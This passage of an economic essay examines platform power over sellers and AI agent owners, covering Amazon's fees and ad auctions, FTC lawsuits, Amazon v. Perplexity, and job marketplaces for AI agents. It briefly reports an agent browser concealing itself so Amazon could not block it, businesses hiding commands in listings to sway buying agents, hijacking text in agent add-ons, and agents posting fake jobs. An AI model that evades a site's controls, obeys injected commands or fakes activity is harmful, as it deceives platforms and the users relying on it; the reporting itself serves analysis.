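Recent fee increases have been smaller than those between 2020 and 2022, when average fulfilment fees rose by about 30%, according to the FTC. Amazon did not raise its US referral or fulfilment fees in 2025, and it announced an average rise of 8 cents a unit for 2026. By July 2026 it was also charging a 3.5% fuel and logistics surcharge, including on its holiday fees (Garland (2026), *Amazon announces 2026 holiday fulfillment fees, advises early shipping*). From January 2027, sellers will pay an average of 19 cents more a unit, or about 0.8% of the average selling price (金融界 (2026), *亚马逊美国站2027年FBA费用调整公布 平均每件商品上调0.19美元*). Fees will rise by 70 cents for small items priced above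 $50 (Rijo (2026), *Amazon sellers face average $0.19 FBA fee rise from January 15, 2027*) and fall for some bulky ones.

Judging by these changes, Amazon doesn't seem to be squeezing its sellers as hard as it can, though it may be restraining itself while it is in court. But sellers told Knox that fees and policies had got worse since the FTC sued (*Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, 2026).

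### How advertising raises the price of access

Amazon's referral fee has stayed at about 15% for most products, but reaching customers has become more expensive because sellers now have to bid against one another for prominent positions they could once earn by having a popular product.

Suppose the seller above makes a sale from one click in ten. With $4.60 to spare on each sale, a click is worth up to 46 cents. Rivals with the same margin will also bid close to 46 cents, so the winning bidder pays most of its profit to Amazon. If none of them advertised and shoppers bought the same number of items, the sellers would share the sales and keep the $4.60 on each. But a seller who stopped alone would lose sales to the others. The FTC says that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on an advertised product, and ILSR says that sellers who don't advertise sell less and then rank lower in the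 unpaid results too.

When the winner of an ad auction pays one cent more than the next-highest bid, a seller with lower costs should keep some of the gain. If a click is worth 60 cents to that seller and 46 cents to the next bidder, the seller pays 47 cents. The FTC alleges in a second lawsuit, filed in August 2026, that Amazon promised advertisers this kind of auction but charged winners their own bid close to 80% of the time. The seller would then pay 60 cents and keep none of the gain. In November the FTC and 22 states added an allegation that Amazon had secretly raised some advertising prices by as much as 250% (Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*).

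Amazon (2026) replies that the average cost of a click on its main search advertisements, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat between 2019 and 2024, while more clicks led to sales. It also says advertisers base their bids on results, not on descriptions of the auction. The promised auction might still have produced lower prices. The argument about bidding is stronger, because a seller who finds advertising too expensive will bid less under any rules. But a seller who trusts the description has good reason to bid the full 60 cents, and may take a long time to learn otherwise.

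A robotaxi platform could use the same method. The owner in the first section made $1.51 of economic rent on each $10 trip. If the platform sold priority for trips, owners with identical cars could bid against each other until they paid the platform almost all of that rent, even with the commission still set at 25% in the contract. A cap on the commission would protect owners only if it covered every payment that affects which car gets the trip.

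### The FTC's case over prices and fulfilment

In its first lawsuit, filed with a group of states in September 2023, the FTC accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly. It challenges both the Prime requirement and the way Amazon treats sellers who charge less on other websites.

Until March 2019, Amazon's US contract openly forbade sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. Amazon had dropped the rule in Europe in 2013, after competition authorities there began investigating. The FTC says that Amazon now gets the same result by monitoring prices on other sites. If it finds a lower price, it removes the seller's offer from the Buy Box, the panel where shoppers click to buy. Nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through that panel.

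The example of the $30 item shows why this could keep fees high everywhere. If a rival marketplace charged 35% for the same services instead of Amazon's 45%, the seller could list the item there for about $25.40 and still receive $16.50. But it would then lose the Buy Box on Amazon, where it makes most of its sales, so it charges $30 on both sites. Shoppers then have no reason to try the rival, and the rival gains little by keeping its fees low.

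Amazon says any shop would refuse to promote a bad deal, and that the FTC would force it to feature higher prices. That defence is fair when a seller responds by lowering its price on Amazon. If the seller raises its price elsewhere instead, shoppers on both sites pay for Amazon's fees. The two sides disagree about which response is more common. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the FTC and the states put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year, a figure no court has yet tested.

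Judge John Chun let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune). Both sides filed their last major pretrial requests in October 2026 and responded to each other's on 25 November. Chun will hear the case without a jury in a trial originally set for October 2026 and now due to start on 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the parties have argued over whether to move the trial again, because a judge in California has called a January start unrealistic for that state's 2022 lawsuit against Amazon over similar pricing practices.

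A seller who began paying higher fees in 2017 will have waited a decade for a ruling, and any remedy could take longer. Someone whose robotaxi lasts four or five years could not count on a lawsuit to save the investment.

### When Amazon sells the same products

Amazon can also watch which products sell well and start selling them itself. In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu measured how often it does so. They recorded about 164,000 products that only independent sellers offered in 2013, in categories such as electronics, toys and sports goods. Ten months later, they checked which ones Amazon had begun to sell.

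Amazon had started selling about 3% of the products Zhu and Liu studied. It tended to choose products that were already successful and to avoid those that took sellers more work to build up. Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon had started selling with similar ones it had not. Amazon's entry increased demand and lowered shipping costs for shoppers, but it made the affected sellers less inclined to expand on the marketplace.

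If the 3% rate continued for five years, Amazon would enter about one product in six, and a higher proportion of the successful ones. That matters because many sellers depend on one or two successful products to pay for the rest. Amazon may have picked products whose demand it could already see rising, in which case the comparison overstates how much its entry helped sales.

Gregory Crawford and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace* (2022), a study of home and kitchen goods in Germany. They found that Amazon's entry had only modest effects on independent sellers, and thought its choices were more consistent with trying to make the marketplace more attractive than with trying to take over sellers' profits.

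Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record volunteers' Amazon search results and found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products from other firms. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one advertisers paid for. Similar products can still differ in ways the extension didn't record, such as how often buyers return them.

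Kwok Hao Lee and Leon Musolff studied Amazon's Buy Box in *Entry into Two-Sided Markets Shaped by Platform-Guided Search* (2021). They did not find that Amazon's treatment of its own offers harmed shoppers, who tended to prefer those offers anyway.

The FTC's evidence comes from internal Amazon documents. Amazon used to show shoppers a panel of products recommended by outside reviewers. After it bought the video doorbell maker Ring, Ring's staff complained that the reviewers were recommending other firms' doorbells. Amazon's head of search objected to favouring the company's own goods. According to the FTC, Amazon then hid some competing products from the panel and decided that, in any category where it had its own product, it would show recommendations only if they included that product. The FTC chose these documents to support its case, but they describe a deliberate policy, which search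 rankings alone could not establish.

These findings are compatible because a shopper who likes Amazon's version just as much suffers no harm, but the independent seller still loses the sale. Evidence that self-preferencing is good or neutral for customers would therefore do little to reassure a robotaxi owner. Tesla could also favour its own cars more easily than Amazon can favour its own goods, because Amazon has to design or buy a competing product first, while Tesla already has an identical car nearby.

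### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's control over what shoppers see is worth less if software browses for them. In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this.

The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity chose not to disclose to websites that the browser was running an agent. Disclosure would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

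Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering its computers without permission, because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, an agent that acts by itself. It also said the Assistant created security risks and might choose a poor price or delivery option. Perplexity answered that its servers never connect to Amazon's, and that the Assistant only does what the customer asks, much as an ordinary browser can fill in an address. It accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day (2026)).

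Amazon won the first ruling in March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's customer accounts. She relied on a 2016 decision against a company that had kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. An appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith held that the customer, not Perplexity, was probably the one entering Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Smith noted that the law is mainly criminal, so courts should read any ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping the agent get in.

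Amazon asked a larger panel of judges to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case continues in the lower court.

The decision gives agents limited protection. Smith confined it to the facts of the case and the meaning of "access" in the two laws, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could presumably forbid customers to use outside agents and close the accounts of those who did, though it would risk losing those customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the ruling potentially gives AI developers a measure of protection.

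Amazon has a financial reason to care about outside agents. If an agent ignores advertisements, Amazon still collects the $4.50 referral fee on the $30 item but may lose the $2.10 of advertising. Its security concerns may still be valid, though the appeals court found its evidence for them limited. Anyone who buys an agent to work inside other people's accounts faces the same uncertainty, because each platform can change its terms after the purchase.

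### Who should decide whether an agent gets in

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies this choice with an economic model of a user, the provider of an AI agent and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up ways of working with the agent, the provider adapts it to the platform, and the platform builds security and fraud protection. Each party then gets the average of what it would add to the gains, taken over every order in which the three could join.

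As a simplified example, suppose an agent creates $120 of value when the platform, the user and the agent's provider cooperate. If the platform can refuse any agent, the user and the provider can create nothing without its consent. If users have a right to choose an agent, suppose the user and the provider can create $90 without the platform's help.

| Share of the $120 | Platform can refuse agents | User has the right to choose |
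|---|---|---|
| User | $40 | $55 |
| Agent's provider | $40 | $55 |
| Platform | $40 | $10 |

Suppose the provider could spend $25 on an improvement that would raise all these values by half. If the platform can refuse agents, the provider would gain only $20 from the improvement, so it wouldn't make it, and everyone would lose an improvement worth $60. If the user has the right to choose, the provider would gain $27.50 and would go ahead. But that right would weaken the platform's incentive to improve its own systems. An equally valuable improvement there would bring the platform $20 when it can refuse agents and only $5 when the user can choose, assuming users and agents could benefit from it without the platform's cooperation.

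If users have the right to choose an agent, the one they choose can overload a website, expose other people's data or make fraud harder to detect, and its provider doesn't bear all of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour a conditional right. A platform would have to admit any agent that met a verifiable standard, for example by acting only with the user's permission, keeping records and limiting how often it contacts the site, but could refuse other agents. In the example, certification would be worth $15 to the provider even without the improvement, so the provider would pay up to $15 to meet the standard.

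Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the argument but do not estimate what would happen at Amazon. Zhang and Xu also find that the platform should keep more control where privacy and security matter most. If Amazon ran the certification and could decide which agents passed, it would regain most of its veto.

A platform may also offer its own agent. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that hosts two of three competing products and earns commission only on those two. Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products. The platform can add an assistant that shows each shopper the best two of the three, or an agent that picks the best one for the shopper to approve.

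The assistant's effect on the hosted sellers' prices depends on which products the platform hosts. If it hosts the best and the worst, the assistant brings in a middling rival and both hosted prices fall. If it hosts the best and the middling one, both hosted prices can rise, because the seller of the middling product may choose to charge choosy shoppers more rather than cut its price to win the others. The seller outside the platform gains in both cases, because it goes from no sales to some.

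Even an assistant that ranks products correctly can leave some shoppers worse off. Suppose a shopper used to pay $60 for a product worth $100 to them, a gain of $40. The price falls to $58, but the assistant shows it beside one that costs $42 and is worth $80 to them. The shopper notices the $16 difference in price more than the difference in quality, so they buy the cheaper product and gain only $38. An agent that chose for them would have bought the better one, for a gain of $42.

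If the platform hosts both the best and the middling product, it earns at least as much with an AI agent as with an AI assistant. But it can earn less than it would with no AI, partly because some sales go to the outside seller. This helps explain why a platform might resist outside agents even while building its own. Amazon now has a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites for its customers. The model assumes fixed commissions and a fixed set of sellers, so it can't be used to predict whether Amazon would raise its fees to recover lost sales.

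### What limits a platform's power

Sellers can, in principle, take their goods elsewhere. Amazon points out that Americans buy more than 80% of retail products in physical shops. But Marketplace Pulse estimates that Amazon has 80% of sales on American online marketplaces, and many small sellers have built their business around it. Selling through a wholesaler is not obviously better. Amazon says wholesalers leave sellers with 38% to 75% of the sale price, compared with about 85% after its referral fee. After all of Amazon's fees, the seller of the $30 item keeps 55%, which is within the wholesalers' range, but those fees also cover delivery.

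These sellers are safer than a Cybercab owner in one respect, because if Amazon's terms become unbearable they can sell their remaining stock elsewhere, even if at a discount. But they can't easily take their reputation with them. A seller with 2,000 good reviews on Amazon starts with none on another marketplace and may need months of low prices to build them up again. Reviews probably matter less for a robotaxi, since passengers care little which of several identical cars arrives, and more for an AI agent whose quality customers can't judge in advance.

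Amazon also needs sellers, who supply most of what it sells, so it would have to restrain its fees if enough of them left. ILSR quotes an internal memo, obtained by a congressional committee, in which an executive reported that the number leaving after one round of fee increases was "nothing significant". New sellers can replace those who give up, so Amazon has to worry only about the overall supply of sellers, not how each one fares.

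Regulators can change the rules more quickly when a law lists forbidden practices in advance. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Amazon's marketplace since March 2024, forbids Amazon from ranking its own products more favourably than rivals' similar products, using sellers' private data to compete with them, or stopping them from charging less elsewhere. The Act also gives sellers access to the data their sales generate, but it doesn't require other marketplaces to display sellers' old Amazon reviews. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

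The act lets Amazon set its own commission, and as adopted in 2022 it has no express rule on customers' AI agents. It applies only to very large platforms that provide certain digital services. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that Uber was providing transport, so the act might not cover a robotaxi network, however large.

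## Marketplaces where AI agents sell work

Some AI agents do paid jobs for strangers, such as research or programming, unlike Perplexity's Assistant, which works for the person who is shopping. In early 2026, several online marketplaces opened to find customers for these agents. An owner who sells through a marketplace depends on it, as Amazon's sellers depend on Amazon, and also on the company whose AI model does most of the agent's work.

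### What the owner of an agent owns

A Cybercab buyer at least gets a car, even if Tesla controls its software, but the owner of an AI agent often has no machine. The owner writes the agent's instructions, connects it to tools such as web search, supplies any private data and opens the accounts it uses. The model that produces the answers usually runs on the computers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The owner rents the model and typically pays by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

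| Part of the agent | Who usually controls it | Can the owner take it to another marketplace? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and private data | The owner | Yes |
| Tools and data feeds | Outside suppliers | Yes, while the supplier keeps selling access |
| Model | The model provider | Yes, on the provider's terms |
| Ratings and reviews | The marketplace | Usually not |

The customer typically pays before the work begins. The marketplace holds the money until the customer accepts the result, then deducts its commission and sends the rest to the owner. The owner uses that payout to pay the model provider and any suppliers of tools or hosting. More businesses would need a share of the customer's payment under the auction proposed in *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), in which "hubs" assemble teams of agents and bid for each task, while separate platforms represent the customers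 and the agents.

Paying by the token suits an owner better than Tesla's fixed subscription does, because an agent without work costs almost nothing. But the provider can change its prices. Many people used to run OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that keeps agents working around the clock, on Anthropic's $20-a-month subscription. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering this under the subscription and began charging for usage, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Suppose an agent did 200 tasks a month on the $20 subscription, or 10 cents a task. If each task uses $3 of model time at the new rates, the monthly bill rises to $600. Anthropic had little reason to keep charging heavy users so little, but anyone who had based a business on the old price had to rethink it.

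### OpenAI's GPT Store

OpenAI made an early attempt at a marketplace of this kind. In November 2023 it let ChatGPT subscribers build their own versions of the chatbot, called GPTs, by adding instructions, files and connections to other services. It promised a store where builders would be able to earn money according to how many people used their GPTs. OpenAI said users had made more than three million GPTs by the time the store opened in January 2024.

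OpenAI said it would start paying American builders in the first quarter of 2024, and it began a test with a small group of them in March. More than a year later, it had not opened the scheme to builders in general or published how much it had paid in the test.

Builders could not charge for their GPTs directly because customers paid OpenAI a single subscription for all of ChatGPT. OpenAI alone would decide how much of that money to share. Even $10 million a year, divided equally among three million GPTs, would have paid only about $3 per GPT. Builders could still use a GPT to attract customers to a paid service elsewhere, and they had risked little more than the time spent making it.

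### Job sites for OpenClaw agents

Each job has a price on the sites that appeared around OpenClaw in early 2026. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer built one of the first, ClawTasks. According to AI Engineering's *Clawdbot Evolves*, a republished summary of the launch, an agent had to stake 10% of the reward before starting a task, and lost the stake if the customer rejected the work or time ran out. Payments were in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar.

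Some ClawTasks jobs went to the first agent to claim them, and others went to the best proposal. A third kind was a contest, in which every agent did the work and only the winner collected the reward. Owners as a group can lose money on contests. If ten agents each use $3 of model time to compete for $15, their owners together pay the model provider $30, twice the reward.

ClawTasks had problems almost immediately. *We Tested 8 AI Agent Earning Platforms in February 2026* (Volner, 2026) found at least 43 tasks on offer, including research jobs that paid from $15, but the site kept going down and had paused paid work. StartClaw (2026), an unofficial guide, reported that ClawTasks offered only unpaid tasks as of 7 February. Neither source gives ClawTasks' total payouts or establishes whether paid work later resumed.

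WORQ, a similar site, takes 5%. Its instructions for agents, *AI Agent Job Marketplace*, include some useful protections for owners. The customer has to deposit the money in advance, the agent gets three attempts at the job, and the site approves the work automatically if the customer doesn't respond within 48 hours. The instructions also show an agent that has earned $8,400 from 42 jobs, but these figures are sample output, not real earnings.

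Other sites charge between 3% and 15%. Clawlancer advertises 5% and Openwork 3%, while AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn* lists a non-refundable 10% fee. The activity records in the table come from *The AI Agent Gig Economy Is Real* (bot bot, 2026), an AI agent's report on its own search for work, and from Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced*, a September 2026 podcast episode.

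| Site | Fee | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| ClawGig | 10% | 3 jobs completed and $26.10 earned by all agents, as of May 2026 |
| dealwork.ai | 15% | 166 listings in May 2026; one agent received $14.99 for seven jobs in September |
| TaskMarket | Not given | About $2,400 paid out between launch and September 2026 |
| WORQ, Clawlancer, Openwork, Claw Earn | 3% to 10% | No totals given |

These amounts are tiny. TaskMarket's homepage showed 32,000 agents online, so its payouts averaged less than 8 cents per agent. The agent that received $14.99 on dealwork.ai then lost $12.60 of it in disputes with customers. The marketplaces have earned little too. If the $26.10 on ClawGig is what agents received after the fee, the site had made $2.90.

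Even successful agents had trouble collecting their pay. Trends.vc describes an operator who signed an agent up to seven sites in one night. TaskMarket accepted all 192 tasks the agent completed, but by morning the operator had no money he could spend. Another site released a payment, but only to a kind of digital wallet he didn't have.

The sites had far more agents than customers. Another agent, Aurora, reports on itself in *25 Bids, 0 Acceptances*, describing a marketplace where most jobs had attracted 15 to 25 bids but had not yet been awarded. According to bot bot, agents had posted some of the jobs on these sites to make the sites look active. These reports are weak evidence, because nobody has audited them and some of their publishers sell advice on the same market. But exaggeration would normally make earnings look larger, and the reported earnings are close to zero.

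Bigger companies have since entered the business. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace in June 2026 where agents can hire and pay one another. OKX already has customers with money in their accounts, which might solve the problem of collecting payment but would not by itself create demand for the work.

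### Many payments, little income

Agents also sell small services directly, such as a price feed that other software pays for per use. Many of these payments use x402, a system that lets a program pay for a single request in USDC. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain network, over 30 days in summer 2026. They totaled $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each on average.

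That is about 5.5 cents a payment. There were 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, or about five sellers for every buyer. The average seller received about $7.60 that month, before paying for a model or any other expenses. Some sellers probably received much more than the average, so most of the others received less.

Some of the payments may not be sales. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, point out that anyone can pay themselves through x402 almost for free, because the firm that processes the payment covers the network fee. The blockchain doesn't record who controls each wallet, so a seller who wants to look popular can send the same few dollars back and forth between their own wallets thousands of times.

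More recent figures look no better. On 5 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* listed 214,572 services, of which 97,660 showed any use. At list prices, thirty days of that use would have cost $87,487, or about 90 cents per active service. AgentMarketIndex warns that this is not actual revenue.

Firms that sell things to agent owners have done better. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed system for classifying agents, more than 180 start-ups sell hosting, add-ons and other services around OpenClaw. In April 2026 their combined revenue exceeded $320,000 a month, an average of about $1,800 each. The payouts in the table of job sites total less than one day of that revenue. Makers of mining machines also did well by selling to people who hoped to earn money with the machines.

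### One agent's account

Suppose an agent does have customers and earns $10 per task. The marketplace takes 20%, which is about what Upwork charges human freelancers, according to Trends.vc. The model costs $3, so the owner keeps $5. Other people notice and set up similar agents, and competition pushes the price down to $5 per task.

| Per task | At first | After others copy the agent | After the model's price halves | After more competition |
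|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $10.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $3.13 |
| Marketplace's fee (20%) | −$2.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.63 |
| Model use | −$3.00 | −$3.00 | −$1.50 | −$1.50 |
| **Owner keeps** | **$5.00** | **$1.00** | **$2.50** | **$1.00** |

When the price halves, the marketplace's fee also halves, but the model costs the same because the agent does the same work. The owner's income therefore falls by 80%, and at $3.75 a task it would be zero.

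A cheaper model helps an owner, but not for long. If the model's price halves, the owner keeps $2.50 a task instead of $1. Every rival gets the same saving, so owners can cut their prices to win customers. If they compete until each is making $1 a task again, the price of a task settles at about $3.13, and customers get the whole benefit. An owner would make a lasting gain only from a saving that rivals couldn't get.

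Copying can hurt owners while helping customers and the model provider. Suppose copying halves the price of a task from $10 to $5, which doubles the number of tasks from 1,000 to 2,000 a month. The marketplace still collects $2,000, the model provider's receipts rise from $3,000 to $6,000, and the owners together make $2,000 instead of $5,000. Customers spend the same $10,000 and get twice as much work.

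These figures overstate the owner's profit if customers reject any of the work, because the owner still pays for the model on every task. An owner breaks even if customers accept 37.5% of the work at $10 a task, or 75% at $5. Bidding also costs money. If 20 identical agents bid for every job, each wins about one in 20. At 5 cents of model time per bid, an owner spends $1 on bids for each job won, which is all of the profit at the $5 price.

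### An experiment with reputation and copying

A good reputation might let an established agent charge more than its copies. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, tested how much it matters with a simulated job site. In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or skip the round to train and improve a skill. The site then ranked the bids using this formula, with some random variation to represent customers' tastes:

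score = reputation^0.6 × (customer's budget ÷ bid)^0.4

An agent that halves its bid raises its score by about 32%. A rival that keeps its bid the same would need a reputation about 59% higher to match that. So an agent with a reputation of 0.5 that bids $5 ties with one that has a reputation of 0.79 and bids $10. Under this rule, an agent with a good reputation can charge much more, but a newcomer can still beat it by bidding low enough.

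The first test used 100 agents that acted at random. When the site let each agent do more jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work because they never had to turn any away. A human freelancer would have left jobs for others once fully booked.

This concentration was lower when there were more types of job. Chiu and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount and 1 if one agent gets everything. It fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score, because agents could succeed in different specialities. An owner would therefore do better in a narrow field than in general writing or research, unless hundreds of others chose the same field.

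They then replaced the random agents with eight AI models and two agents that followed simple fixed rules, and ran the market ten times. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15.0% of the market with bids that averaged 55% of the customer's budget. GPT-5 followed with 14.2%, although its winning bids averaged 74%.

The simulation leaves out the cost of running the models, which could change who comes out ahead. On a job with a $10 budget, a 20% fee and $3 of model use, the owner of the lower-bidding agent would keep $1.40 and the owner of the other would keep $2.92. GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small model, may cost less to run, which would narrow the gap.

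When the marketplace revealed the previous round's winning bids, agents undercut one another, and late in the simulation the average winning bid was 61% of the budget instead of 71%. With the same fee and model cost, that would reduce the owner's profit on a $10 job from $2.68 to $1.88. Agents also trained less when they could see these bids. A marketplace may well publish them anyway to attract customers.

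The instructions an owner gives an agent can matter even if everyone rents the same model. Chiu and colleagues wrote instructions that made an agent assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead. Agents with these instructions won an average of 14.3% of the market, while agents running on the same model with two standard sets of instructions won 9.7% and 9.3%. But the advantage would disappear if everyone used these instructions, which anyone can now read.

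### An experiment with how agents choose

The customer may also use an agent, which then decides whom to hire. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated such a market, with AI agents representing both sides. The larger version had 100 customers who wanted a meal or building work and 300 businesses that offered it. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. It succeeded only if the order met all the customer's requirements, and did better the less it paid.

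When the search tool gave the customers' agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results made their choices even worse. As the list grew from three results to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer lists.

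The customers' agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the model that compared offers most widely, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time in the market for building work.

If real customers' agents behaved like this, owners would compete on speed as well as price. Suppose an owner makes $5 on each job. At GPT-4.1's selection rates, the owner's agent would earn $300 from 100 offers if they always arrived first, and about $67 if they always arrived third. It would be worth paying up to about $2.30 per offer to move from third place to first. Model providers and hosting firms could charge for faster service and collect much of that gain, as Amazon does when sellers bid for prominent positions. A marketplace that ran its own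 agents could also favour them by delivering their offers first.

A marketplace could treat businesses more fairly by holding all offers until a deadline and then presenting them together. Better models may also fix the problem, because the experiment used models from 2025 and some already resisted other tricks. Bansal and colleagues had businesses invent awards, fake customer reviews or hide commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and some smaller models sent many more payments to the dishonest businesses.

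An owner may not notice that an agent is getting poor deals. Anthropic had agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* reports that people whose agents ran on the company's stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got better deals than those whose agents ran on its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. It also reports that the people with the weaker model didn't realise they were at a disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. If a stronger model does earn its user more, its provider can charge more for it.

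### How agents differ from cars

Setting up a competing AI agent takes only some instructions and an account, while a Cybercab owner's competitor has to buy another car. Aurora reports paying $0.003 to register an identity on one marketplace.

Even without copies, a successful agent may earn its owner a lot and leave much less work for everyone else. The owner can run it a thousand times at once for customers anywhere, as long as the model provider has the capacity. With robotaxis, even a mediocre car gets a passenger when the better ones are busy.

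People could still drive MisterGreen's Teslas after the price cuts, but an agent whose only advantage is a workaround for a model's weakness has nothing left to sell once a new model lacks that weakness. The owner can switch to the new model, but so can every rival, and customers may now be able to do the job themselves by asking a chatbot.

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) suggests how quickly customers might switch agents. It simulated ten users who chose among six AI models to answer factual questions and remembered which had answered correctly. A seventh, more accurate model then joined and took 36% of the questions in the second half of the simulation. The previous leader kept its 29% share, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 21% to 12% and Grok 4.1's from 14% to 4%. The users could switch freely, which is realistic for a simple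 question but less so for a business that has built its work around one agent.

The model provider can also sell the same service. In October 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers upload documents and ask questions about them, which small firms had been charging for using OpenAI's models. The provider has a large cost advantage over businesses that rent its model. Suppose it costs the provider $1 to run the model for the task in the account above. The provider makes $2 when it rents the model to an agent's owner for $3, and it would make the same $2 by selling the finished work directly to customers for $3, if it could reach them at no extra cost. The owner loses money on the marketplace at any price below $3.75.

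In other respects, an agent is safer to own than a car. The owner has no loan to repay, doesn't lose several thousand dollars a year to depreciation, and can stop at any time. An owner who dislikes one marketplace can list the agent on others. Because the owner has invested so little, a marketplace also has less scope to impose worse terms afterwards. But the small investment also lets many people try, so owners who succeed soon face competitors.

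### What could let owners keep their income

Some agents are hard to copy. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Hadfield and Koh, notes that companies can train commercial models further on their own data. An agent trained on 20 years of a firm's repair records could do a job that no general model can. Suppose a mistake costs the customer $20, and an ordinary agent makes one in 15% of tasks while the specialist makes one in 5%. The specialist's work is worth $2 more per task, so its owner can charge up to $7 when others charge $5. After paying the platform's fee and the cost of the model, the owner keeps $2.60 per task instead of $1.

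Yang and colleagues also argue that specialised agents often beat larger general models in their own field and cost less to run. This advantage lasts only while the data stay private and the general models don't catch up. Owners also take a risk when they install add-ons. *ASTELD* cites an assessment of the more than 40,000 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw. The assessment found that 8% tried to copy data out without permission and 36% contained text that could hijack an agent.

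Customers' trust is also valuable, but the marketplace may end up controlling it. Volner found that a good rating on one site doesn't carry over to another, so an owner who leaves has to start again without one. Volner also concluded that agents earn more from regular clients than from marketplace listings. In the $5 example, the owner would avoid the $1 fee if a client hired the agent directly, which would double the profit to $2 before the cost of taking payments. The owner would then have to find clients without the marketplace's help, as other small businesses do.

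Some customers also want somebody to take responsibility for the work. A person who needs a tax return done may choose an accountant who will cover any penalty, even if an anonymous agent would charge half the price. An agent's owner who offers a guarantee like this has to charge enough to pay for the mistakes. If one task in 100 goes wrong and costs $200, the guarantee costs the owner an average of $2 a task. With a 20% marketplace fee, the owner has to charge $2.50 more to cover it. The guarantee brings in extra profit only if the owner makes fewer mistakes than rivals, or if customers will pay more than the average cost to avoid the risk. That favours people with professional knowledge and insurance over those who have only bought an agent.

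Open-weight models make the owner less dependent on a single provider. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can run it and companies can compete to host it. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* explains how to switch an OpenClaw agent to such a model, either through a hosting company or on the owner's computer. GPT-OSS-120B, which won the largest share of the simulated job market, is also open-weight.

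If an open-weight model cut the cost of doing the $5 task from $3 to $1, the owner would keep $3 instead of $1. But rivals can download the same model, and once they all have, any owner could cut the price to $1.25 without losing money. Open-weight models protect owners from a provider's price increases, but not from price competition with other owners.
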